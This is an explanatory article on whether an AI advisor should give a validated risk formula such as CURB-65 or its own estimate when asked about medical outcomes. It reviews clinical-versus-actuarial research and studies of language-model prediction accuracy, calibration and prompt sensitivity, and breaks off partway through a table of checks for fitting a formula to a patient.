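# Should an AI Advisor Recommend a Validated Formula over Its Own Assessment?

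## Formulas, expert judgement and AI estimates

People often ask AI assistants to predict what will happen to a particular person, such as whether a patient will die within a month, whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, or whether someone in distress will attempt suicide. For many of these questions, researchers have published a formula, a fixed rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a score or a probability. Doctors tend to call such a rule a risk score or a prediction model, and psychologists call it an actuarial tool. An assistant asked one of these questions has to choose between the formula and its own reading of the case, and the two will sometimes disagree.

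Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that her 78-year-old father went into hospital last night with pneumonia. She pastes in the admission note and asks how likely he is to survive the stay. The assistant can direct her to a pneumonia risk score and explain which facts to enter, or it can find those facts in the note and calculate the score itself. It can also give an AI estimate, which is a probability or risk rating that a language model produces from its own reading of a case, without running a formula. Or it can combine the score with its own estimate. Psychologists and doctors have argued about a very similar choice since the 1920s, with a human expert in place of the assistant, so their research is the natural place to start.

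### How researchers build and test a formula

CURB-65, a widely used pneumonia score, is a simple example. *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003) pooled three studies that had followed pneumonia patients in the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands. It used 80% of the data to develop the score and kept the rest for testing. CURB-65 gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The share of patients who died was 0.7% for no points, 3.2% for one, 3% for two, 17% for three, 41.5% for four and 57% for five.

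If the father is confused and has a urea of 9, but gets no points for breathing rate or blood pressure, the point for his age brings his total to three. The formula then gives 17%, the death rate among past patients with three points. The calculation uses nothing else from the admission note. Chance also affects the figures somewhat, since they show a lower death rate with two warning signs than with one, which is hard to believe.

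A formula is validated when someone has tested it against real outcomes in people whose data were not used to build it. This test matters because any set of cases contains accidental patterns, and a rule that fits them will look better on those cases than on new ones. For example, *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a systematic review, reports that an older British Thoracic Society rule flagged 87.5% of the patients who died in the 1987 study that produced it, which had 511 patients. In a 1991 study of 245 new patients, it flagged 70% of those who died. The share of survivors it correctly left unflagged rose from 78.7% to 84.2%, so the rule did not perform worse in every respect, but a doctor who relied on the original 87.5% figure would have missed more deaths than expected.

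Validation does not show whether a formula improves on a doctor's own judgement. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* treats that comparison as a separate and vital step. Some researchers want it done early because they think a rule that adds nothing to judgement is not worth testing in a trial.

### Measures of accuracy

A method can be good in one respect and poor in another, so researchers use several measures. Discrimination is how well a method ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random person with the outcome ranks above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, two patients who died might have had predicted risks of 42% and 10%, and three who survived might have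 had 17%, 3% and 1%. The patient who died has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a patient who died and a survivor, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The Pneumonia Severity Index, another pneumonia score, reached 0.84 in the 14,199 patients whose data its developers used to build it.

Halving all five predictions would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. The halved figures could still badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of 200 patients given a 20% risk of death, about 40 should die. If only 20 die, the predicted risk is twice the observed risk, even if the method ranks patients well. The daughter in the example needs good calibration above all, because she wants to know one man's chances. Discrimination matters more to a ward deciding which of nine patients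 should get its four intensive-care beds.

The base rate is the share of a population that has the outcome. If 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients die, the base rate of death is 10%. The base rate strongly affects how likely a patient with a high score is to die. *Validity of Pneumonia Severity Assessment Scores in Africa and South Asia*, a meta-analysis, estimates that a CURB-65 score of 3 or more flags 70% of the patients who die (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of survivors unflagged (its specificity). Among the 1,000 patients, the score would flag 70 of the 100 who die and 90 of the 900 who survive. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who die, here 70 of 160, or 44%. If the base rate were 1%, the score would flag 7 of the 10 patients who die and 99 of the 990 who survive, and its positive predictive value would fall below 7%.

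A likelihood ratio expresses the same information in a form that can be used across populations, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of the outcome. Here it is 0.70 divided by 0.10, or 7. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 7 to 9, or 7 chances in 16, which is again 44%. The confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 0.25 to 0.94, so the 7 is better used as an illustration than for clinical decisions.

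The Brier score is the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, with a death coded 1 and a survival coded 0, so lower is better. Suppose three patients have predicted risks of death of 10%, 20% and 70%, and only the third dies. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, so the Brier score is about 0.047. A Brier score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 10% of patients die, a forecaster who gives every patient a 10% risk scores 0.09 without distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

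### The comparison with human experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, the earliest comparison of a formula with experts that Grove and Meehl knew of. Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Two prison psychiatrists also predicted how men would do on parole. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also made no prediction in an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count gave one for every man.

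Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected this and similar studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" prediction he meant any conclusion an expert reaches informally. Statistical, or actuarial, prediction combines the facts using a rule based on past frequencies. In the passages reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the exception rested on a statistical error and was really a tie.

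One of the studies followed 162 first-year students at Minnesota. A clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. For men, the clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with later grades and the counsellors' 0.35; for women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl treated these differences as not significant, and he was cautious about the whole collection. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and few reported results for individual clinicians, so an outstanding clinician could have gone unnoticed.

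Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in *Science* in 1989 and set two conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula should work from the same data, and the formula's accuracy should not come from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), they trace both conditions to the 1954 book and concede that many studies give the expert and the formula different data. If the expert has all the formula's data plus more and still predicts less accurately, that is strong evidence for the formula, but if the expert predicts more accurately, the extra information may be the whole reason.

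The largest test of the question is a meta-analysis of 136 studies led by Meehl's colleague William Grove, published in full in 2000. According to Grove and Meehl's preliminary account, the studies contained 617 separate comparisons on health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. Grove's team excluded studies in which the formula and the clinicians judged different people, or in which only the clinicians could decline hard cases. They counted a study as favouring either method only if its median difference was at least roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct. They found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician. The final paper moved one study from the formula's wins to the ties, and put the average advantage of formulas at about 10% in accuracy.

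The clinician had more information than the formula in most of these studies, and never had less. The 8 studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how well they did. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, had similar results. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that 52% of the 48 comparisons in that meta-analysis favoured statistical methods, 38% found the two similar and 10% favoured clinicians.

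Nearly half of Grove's studies, 64 in all, were ties. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula, because a formula usually costs less than a case conference. Their argument about cost is sound, but it does not show that the formula was more accurate in those studies.

### Why formulas tended to win

When formulas predict better than experts, consistency is part of the reason. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while an expert's answer shifts with mood, context and irrelevant detail. Researchers can isolate this effect by fitting a simple weighted sum to an expert's past judgements and using the sum in place of the expert. The sum reflects only how the expert weighs the facts on average, yet it usually predicts better than the expert.

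Weights also matter, though less than one might expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects several studies that compared ways of combining the same facts. The table gives each method's correlation with the real outcome, where 1 is perfect prediction. "Fitted weights" are the weights that worked best on one set of cases and were then tested on another.

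| What the study predicted | Experts | Weighted sum copied from the experts | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

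Equal weights beat the experts in every row. In the admissions example, the formula just put a test score, college grades and a rating of the college's selectivity on a common scale and added them up. The common scale is essential, because adding raw test scores to raw grades would give the test nearly all the influence. This may explain why unweighted sums of raw scores did comparatively poorly in Grove's meta-analysis. The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the ordering is the same in the other rows.

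Crude weights work because different weightings give similar rankings, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. For two unrelated facts, a sum that counts the first double correlates 0.80 with a sum that counts the second double. Fitted weights pick up noise when there are few cases. According to Dawes, they start to outperform equal weights at about 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula. Fitting clearly helped in the psychosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores.

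Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and bad at combining them. This fits a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal at the time. Doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

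The remaining advantage of a formula is that whoever maintains it can compare its predictions with outcomes and adjust it. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many clinical psychologists check years later whether their forecasts about clients were right.

Recht adds a mathematical reason that has nothing to do with human weakness. Take all the patients whose recorded facts are identical, and let *q* be the share of them who die. If a forecaster gives each of them the probability *p*, the average Brier score for the group is

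*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible prediction for the group is its death rate, which is what a formula estimates. The contest takes this form only if there is a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the facts, and methods are judged on their average performance. Recht regards the contest as rigged in the statistician's favour because these rules determine which method is best before anyone makes a prediction.

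The algebra also shows how an expert could outperform the formula. The expert could know something that distinguishes patients whom the formula treats as the same, or the formula's estimate of *q* could be wrong because its developers had too few cases or because patients and treatments have changed since. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they lose their accuracy within years.

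### Fields where experts keep up

The best evidence against a general rule in favour of formulas comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested diagnostic formulas and doctors on the same patients, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. In 36 comparisons, the formula and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in 9 of those 36 the formula also raised fewer false alarms. The formula missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons and fewer in only 2, and in those 2 it raised more false alarms. Most of the studies had design weaknesses, and the most common one would tend to make the formula look more accurate than it is.

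A typical study covered 7,940 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. Doctors' judgement caught 69% of the clots and correctly cleared 70% of the patients without one. The Wells score, a standard formula for the condition, caught 68% and cleared 72%. In other studies, some of the apparent differences between doctors and the formula come from the threshold each uses for suspecting a clot. In a group of 607 patients, doctors caught 54% of clots and cleared 76% of the patients without one. The Wells score caught 79% and cleared 57% with a low cut-off, but with a higher cut-off it caught 59% and cleared 78%, close to the doctors' results.

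These studies concern diagnosis, which is whether a patient has a disease now, but the father's case calls for a prognosis. Doctors have sometimes beaten formulas at prognosis too. Dawes and colleagues discuss a 1989 study in which a specialist in intensive care predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score calculated from physiological measurements and chronic illness. They reply that the contest was unequal, because the specialist had met the patients, taken their histories and examined them, and the score did not include what the specialist learned by doing so. Two years later a new version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. On this view, when an expert beats a formula, researchers can learn which facts to include in the next one.

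The reply is convincing about how best to combine a fixed set of facts. It helps less in deciding whom to believe today, since a patient's family cannot consult a formula that nobody has built yet. If a doctor at the bedside knows something important that the current score omits, the doctor's figure may be the better one. Such exceptional facts can justify an override, which means setting aside or changing a formula's result because of something known about the case. The doctor and the score may also each have information that the other lacks. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* suggests that one score may have outdone emergency doctors in Iran because it included laboratory results that they had not seen, while the doctors knew the patients' medical histories and the score did not. We can learn little about either method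 of reasoning from a result like that, because the doctors and the score used different information.

### Where an AI estimate fits

A language model that reads the father's admission note resembles Meehl's clinician in that it works from free text, can respond to any detail there, and gives each detail a weight that nobody has written down. Being a computation is not enough to place it with the formulas. Long before such models existed, Grove and Meehl wrote that all actuarial procedures are mechanical but not all mechanical procedures are actuarial, and that a computer-printed interpretation is not a statistical prediction just because a computer printed it. In their meta-analysis, a method also had to give precisely reproducible results to count as mechanical. A language model can fail to meet this requirement, since many assistants choose their words partly at random and may give 15%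 on one attempt and 25% on the next.

The reasons why formulas beat clinicians apply only partly to AI models. A model may well have learned published death rates, and perhaps the CURB-65 table itself, from its training text, so its estimate of the base rate could be better than a tired doctor's. But general training on text does not fit its answers to the recorded outcomes of a known group of pneumonia patients, as the developers of a risk score do. The model also has less of the doctor's main advantage over a formula. It can use details in the note that the formula ignores, but it has only the written note and has not examined the father. Grove and Meehl could favour the formula in ties because it cost less, but that reason is much weaker when an AI estimate takes seconds.

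The studies behind the 1954 book and the 2000 meta-analysis predate language models, so they do not show how accurate an AI estimate is. At the end of the book, in a passage Recht quotes, Meehl responded to clinicians who felt sure that a case was different by proposing to count how often they had been right when they felt that way. Researchers can do the same for a language model, using the same patients and records they give the formula.

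## How accurate AI estimates are on medical outcomes

Several research teams have made such a count for language models, and their results depend heavily on what they compare the AI with. A few teams use a published bedside score such as CURB-65. Most use a statistical model that they trained on records from the same hospitals as the test patients. That model reflects how patients fare at those hospitals, and it can use far more facts than a doctor would add up by hand.

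Models trained on a hospital's own records can be much more accurate than published scores. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, the published severity scores SOFA and SAPS-II had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.79 for death within 30 days. Models trained on the hospital's records reached about 0.90, although they used only the first 6 hours of each stay and the scores used 24. The study did not test AI estimates, but an AUC of 0.85 would have placed them above both scores and below every trained model. The daughter asking about her father's pneumonia can look up CURB-65 but has no trained model to use, so the comparison between AI estimates and published scores matters more to her.

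### Published scores for heart disease, surgery and pneumonia

The largest comparison of AI estimates with a named formula concerns heart disease. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2023 and 2024, with the Pooled Cohort Equations and the Framingham Risk Score. Both are standard formulas for the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

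The researchers invented 20,000 people with random values for 20 risk factors, asked each model ten times for each person's ten-year risk, and fitted a weighted sum to each model's answers. They then applied these weighted sums, rather than the models themselves, to 357,113 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Within ten years, 6.4% of those people had a major cardiovascular event. The c-index in the table is the chance that, of two people, the one who has the event sooner had the higher predicted risk. It is like the AUC, but for outcomes that occur at different times.

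| Method | C-index | Average predicted risk (observed: 6.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.740 | 11.8% |
| Copy of GPT-4 | 0.736 | 13.7% |
| Copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.732 | 7.9% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.726 | 7.9% |
| Framingham Risk Score | 0.720 | 14.2% |

All three copies ranked people slightly better than the formulas did, but they used more facts about each person than either formula does. Like the weighted sums that Dawes copied from human experts, these copies may well predict better than the models they were copied from, because the models gave varying answers to the same question and the copies did not. An assistant that answers once about one person could therefore do worse than the table suggests.

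The average predicted risks vary much more than the rankings. The copy of GPT-4 predicted about twice as many events as occurred, while the copy of Gemini came as close to the actual number as the better formula did. UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than average, which may partly explain why all five averages are too high.

Han and colleagues used the same method to look for mistakes in what the models had learned. Doctors estimate kidney function from age, sex and a blood test, and an older formula raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. Medical experts have since rejected that adjustment, and the current formula leaves it out. GPT-4's estimates were still 15% higher for Black patients and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 23% higher, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's differed by less than 1%.

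Two further studies of heart risk use written case descriptions. *Benchmarking large language models for cardiovascular risk stratification using clinical vignettes* tested eleven models on 30 cases, and *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) compared models with clinicians. Both studies mark an answer as correct if it matches the risk category that European guidelines assign using the SCORE2 formula. Because the formula supplies the correct answers, the studies can show whether a model reproduces the formula's category but not whether the model's own estimate would be more accurate than the formula's.

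The evidence on surgery has a similar weakness. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* tested small open models on patients with a badly narrowed heart valve. A model given treatment guidelines separated low-risk patients from the rest with 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for an approach based on EuroSCORE II, the usual formula for heart surgery. The margins of error overlap. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the hospital's team of specialists, so we can't tell from this result which method better predicts death.

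A study from Washington University in St. Louis tested language models against real complications after surgery. According to Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication, the models had higher accuracy and precision than the NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator, a widely used tool, but NSQIP identified a larger share of the complications (higher sensitivity). WashU's *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes* explains that the models were tailored to surgical notes, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate a general assistant would be.

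The closest evidence for the father's illness is *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, which covers 599 patients with severe pneumonia. ChatGPT had an AUC of 0.78 for predicting death within 28 days, and Gemini and Claude each had 0.75. The study appears to have combined each model's estimate with a network trained on four-fifths of the patients, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of the AI estimates alone. All the patients were severely ill, which makes them harder to rank by risk than a typical mix of mild and severe cases.

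### Early tests against trained models

More studies compare AI with trained models, and AI did badly in the older ones. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 patients from each of two American hospitals. At one, the task was to predict whether a patient would go home within 24 hours. GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.63 and GPT-3.5 had 0.54, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on the hospital's data. At the other, the task was to predict whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.60 and GPT-3.5 had 0.52, compared with 0.89 for the trained model.

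The trained model also had the best (lowest) Brier scores. For intensive care, GPT-3.5's Brier score of 0.06 looks better than GPT-4's 0.22, but this is misleading because GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance. Its score was probably low because few patients needed intensive care and it gave almost everyone a low risk.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 came out in 2023. The discharge task also relied partly on logs of staff activity in the hospital's computer system, which a general language model is unlikely to have learned to interpret.

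### Brain haemorrhage patients in intensive care

A much newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, did far better at ranking. Kuo, Chen and colleagues used it through the ChatGPT website in March 2026 and published *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* that July. The patients were in intensive care at three hospitals with bleeding in the brain. The researchers had earlier trained their own model on 1,016 of these patients to predict death in hospital. They tested that model and GPT-5.3 Instant on another 435, of whom 86 died.

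Both methods received the same 18 facts about each patient, such as whether their pupils reacted to light, their score on a standard coma scale, and whether they needed drugs to support their blood pressure. The researchers tried four prompts. The first asked only for a number between 0 and 1 for each patient. The second added example patients from the training data, all of whom had died. The third asked the AI to reason step by step, and the fourth included the examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

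The table gives the AUC for each prompt and the "best" cut-off, which maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. The two columns on deaths follow from the sensitivity and specificity that Kuo and colleagues report. With the plain prompt, for example, the estimate was at least 50% for 83 of the 86 patients who died and about 154 of the 349 survivors. So 83 of the 237 patients with estimates that high died, or 35%.

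| Method | AUC | Deaths among patients given 50% or more | Best cut-off | Deaths among patients at or above the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.913 | 75% | 0.16 | 54% |
| AI, plain prompt | 0.874 | 35% | 0.86 | 44% |
| AI, examples of deaths | 0.861 | 28% | 0.86 | 43% |
| AI, step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 39% | 0.88 | 43% |
| AI, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 40% | 0.74 | 43% |

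The AI ranked patients by risk of death well, though less well than the trained model, but its probabilities were much too high. With the plain prompt, only 35% of the patients it gave a 50% or higher chance of dying died, as did only 44% of those it gave 86% or higher.

The cut-offs point the same way, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Suppose we are deciding whether to flag a further group of *n* patients whose real risk of death is *r*. Flagging them catches *nr* more of the 86 deaths, so sensitivity rises by *nr*/86. It also wrongly flags *n*(1 − *r*) of the 349 survivors, so specificity falls by *n*(1 − *r*)/349. The gain exceeds the loss when

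*r*/(1 − *r*) > 86/349,

which means when *r* is above the base rate of about 20%. The best cut-off therefore falls where the real risk is about 20%, whatever number a method attaches to that risk. The trained model's number was 16%, which is close. The AI's was between 74% and 88%. A patient whom the AI put at 86% with the plain prompt thus had a real risk nearer to 20%, although with only 86 deaths chance can move the best cut-off a good deal.

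The death counts show that the AI overestimated risk in these runs. Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis, and they reasonably warn readers not to take the cut-offs as direct evidence of poor calibration.

The cut-offs and counts don't show that the AI misjudged who was sicker, because inflating every estimate leaves the ranking intact. A hospital, unlike a single user, could also correct the inflation. Once it had recorded enough of the AI's estimates and the outcomes, it could work out how often the predicted outcome occurs among its patients when the AI estimates 86%.

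We also can't infer from these results how far off GPT-5.3 Instant would be in an ordinary conversation about one patient. For each prompt, the researchers submitted all 435 patients in a single request. They also told the AI that the number should represent the "relative" likelihood of death, which may have encouraged it to produce a severity score instead of the probability that someone wants when they ask an assistant "what are his chances?"

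### Survival times in cancer

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw et al., 2026) tested how well the July 2026 version of GPT-5.6-Sol could answer a question patients ask: how long do they have left to live? The researchers turned each patient's record into a short paragraph and asked the model for the patient's chance of being alive at every half-year up to ten years. They compared its estimates with those of random survival forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained one forest for each type of cancer and each source of patients.

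The test patients had lung, breast, bowel, pancreatic or prostate cancer. About 5,000 came from a public dataset called MSK-CHORD and about 18,200 from Providence, a network of 51 American hospitals. The Providence data are private, so the AI could not have seen them in training.

The AI's estimates of survival time were often close to the forest's in accuracy. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For bowel cancer at Providence, the errors were 7.71 and 6.54 years. The AI did better than the forest for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, with an error of 5.52 years against 6.58, but only 35% of those patients had died, so the researchers had to estimate the true survival times of the rest. An average error of five and a half years also makes a forecast of little use to a patient.

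The AI ranked patients less accurately than the forest in all ten groups. Its c-index was 0.72 for lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, compared with 0.76 for the forest, and 0.75 for prostate cancer, compared with 0.82.

The researchers also tested whether the predicted survival curves were calibrated. If they are, about a tenth of patients should die while their own curve falls from 100% to 90%, another tenth while it falls from 90% to 80%, and so on. The AI's curves failed this test in all ten groups. (The paper's discussion reports two passes for the AI at Providence, but the table of test results lists none.) The forest passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD and for one of the five at Providence. With thousands of patients, the test detects even small errors, so a failure does not mean that the curves were far off. But for nearly every cancer, the AI increasingly underestimated survival over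 longer periods, so a patient who relied on it would tend to get too pessimistic a forecast.

Inconsistency between repeated AI estimates mattered little here. When the researchers asked the AI the MSK-CHORD questions three times, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by only about three months.

### Free-text notes and structured records

The studies above gave the AI a fixed list of facts, or a paragraph written from one. A language model might have more of an advantage with notes that doctors wrote in their own words. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on notes and structured records separately. Its current version uses models run in April 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

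The main test used 200 intensive-care patients from the Boston hospital, of whom 17 died there and 53 returned within 30 days. The trained models could learn from up to 8,750 other patients. The table gives the best AUC for each kind of model.

| Prediction and source | AI estimate | Model trained on 10 patients | Model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from structured records | 0.86 (GPT-4o) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
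| Readmission, from structured records | 0.74 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Death, from notes | 0.98 (DeepSeek-R1) | not tested | 0.91 |
| Readmission, from notes | 0.88 (o3-mini-high) | not tested | 0.78 |

The comparison on notes, which AI appears to win clearly, has two serious problems. First, the notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. A summary written after a patient has died, or after doctors have stopped trying to cure them, can easily reveal the outcome. No such document exists on the father's first night in hospital. Second, the trained models read only the first 512 tokens of each summary (a few hundred words), while the AI could read 8,192.

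Readmission is the fairer test because people would want to predict it at the end of a stay. Even there, the AI had much more to read. Performance also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1, the best at predicting death from notes, had an AUC of only 0.58 for readmission.

With structured records, the AI did better than any model trained on ten patients but clearly worse than the best models trained on all the data. It beat some of the simpler models trained on all the data, such as decision trees and random forests. These records also ran up to the end of the stay, so the AI and the trained models had an easier task than forecasting at admission. The AUCs for death are uncertain by several points because there were only 17 deaths.

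Zhu and colleagues do not report calibration, but they found a related weakness in a second test, on 200 COVID-19 patients from a hospital in China. GPT-4o was very good at separating patients who died from those who survived (AUC 0.97), but its predictions of length of stay were off by an average of 14.6 days, when the average stay was only 7.1 days. Models trained on just ten patients were typically off by three to six days. A few local examples were enough for these models to learn roughly how long that hospital kept patients, which GPT-4o could not estimate from its general knowledge.

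Other striking results are also based on small numbers of deaths. In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, a language model had an AUC of 0.99 for death within two days and 0.93 for death within 230 days, but only 24 of the 250 patients died during the whole period. The study did not compare the model with a published score.

### When there are few past patients to learn from

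Some diseases are so rare that nobody has enough patient records to build a good formula. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) studied this situation with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers gave each model 10, 20 or 50 past patients with known outcomes and asked it to estimate the outcomes of 400 others. They trained five conventional machine-learning methods on the same examples.

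One of the three datasets concerned prognosis and covered 1,205 emergency patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection; 191 of them died within 30 days. The other two concerned diagnosis, one of whether stomach cancer had spread to the lymph nodes and the other of which type of leukaemia a patient had. With ten examples, the AI's AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the three datasets, and the conventional methods needed about 50 examples to do as well. For sepsis, the AI clearly outperformed every other method with 10 or 20 examples. Its results also depended much less on which patients were used as examples.

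To find out why, Bigan and Dufour removed the medical meaning from the data. They replaced names such as "lactic acid" with codes such as "C11", rescaled the values and called the outcomes 0 and 1. The AI's advantage disappeared. Its lead had come from prior medical knowledge, such as what a high lactic acid level means for a patient with sepsis, rather than from finding better patterns in the numbers.

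The AI's probabilities were again poor. Bigan and Dufour used the probability that the model internally assigned to the word "survives" or "dies", rather than asking it to state a percentage, and nearly all were close to 0 or 1. After they adjusted the probabilities using the known outcomes of the examples, the Brier scores were similar to those of the best conventional methods, which had no such adjustment. The adjusted probabilities still varied a lot from one set of examples to another. These results may not apply to an assistant that writes "about 20%", because it produces its number differently. Bigan and Dufour both work at a company called TinyPred, so a repeat by an independent team would be useful.

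### Which tasks suit an AI estimate

When there are many past patients and the important facts are recorded, the best trained models rank patients better than AI estimates do. The gap in AUC or c-index is usually between 0.04 and 0.09, much smaller than the one Brown and colleagues found. With only a handful of past cases, AI estimates tend to do better. They may also do better on free text, but a convincing test would have to use notes written before the outcome was known and give all of them to both the AI and the trained model.

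The heart disease study suggests that AI estimates rank patients by risk about as well as published bedside scores, but there is little other evidence on this comparison. GPT-4o's 0.86 in *ClinicRealm* is not comparable with the 0.73 for SOFA and 0.79 for SAPS-II, even though all three figures come from the same hospital. GPT-4o had records up to the end of the stay and predicted death in hospital, while the scores used data from the first 24 hours and predicted death within 30 days.

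The most consistent weakness of AI estimates is calibration, or how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Calibration matters more to the daughter than to a ward that only has to rank its patients by risk. CURB-65 may rank patients no better than an AI estimate would, but its 17% figure is an observed death rate.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change an estimate. In the brain haemorrhage study, it hardly affected how patients ranked by risk but strongly affected the level of risk they were given. The plain prompt gave about 237 of the 435 patients a risk of at least 50%, and adding examples of deaths raised that number to about 301. In *ClinicRealm*, prompts sometimes changed the ranking too. When Zhu and colleagues added units, normal ranges and a worked example, GPT-4o's AUC for death rose from 0.77 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.74 to 0.84, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from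 0.78 to 0.77. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because there were only 17 deaths. Still, an accuracy figure applies to a model with a particular prompt, so a user who words the question differently may get different accuracy.

All of these models are older than the ones people now use. The leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November. GPT-5.6-Sol is about four months older, and the brain haemorrhage study used its model eight months earlier. The *ClinicRealm* results date from April 2025, and the version of GPT-4o in the small-sample study is from August 2024.

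Newer models may well rank patients by risk more accurately. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues tried nine OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest, partly because of its results on a separate set of patients. Calibration may improve more slowly, because it depends on knowing how often similar patients die in a particular place and year, and a model that lacks the data cannot work out that rate through better reasoning. GPT-5.6-Sol failed every calibration test in the cancer study.

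## Checking that a formula fits the person and the question

A formula's percentages are useful only if they come from counts of the outcome the user is asking about, in people like the one the user has in mind. The 17% for the father with pneumonia comes from patients treated more than twenty years ago. Before recommending CURB-65, an assistant should check whether that figure is likely to hold for a man like him in his hospital today.

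The table lists seven checks in the order an assistant should make them. The first two take little work and can rule out a formula before anyone looks for evidence about it.

| Check | How a failure shows itself | What to do then |
|---|---|---|
| The formula predicts the outcome and period the user asks about | Its developers defined the outcome differently or followed people for a different time | Look for a better match, or state exactly what the figure covers |
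| The person resembles those it was tested on | Their age, illness or test results fall outside the groups studied, though a calculator may still return a number | Find a formula for that group, or explain which way the result is likely to be wrong |
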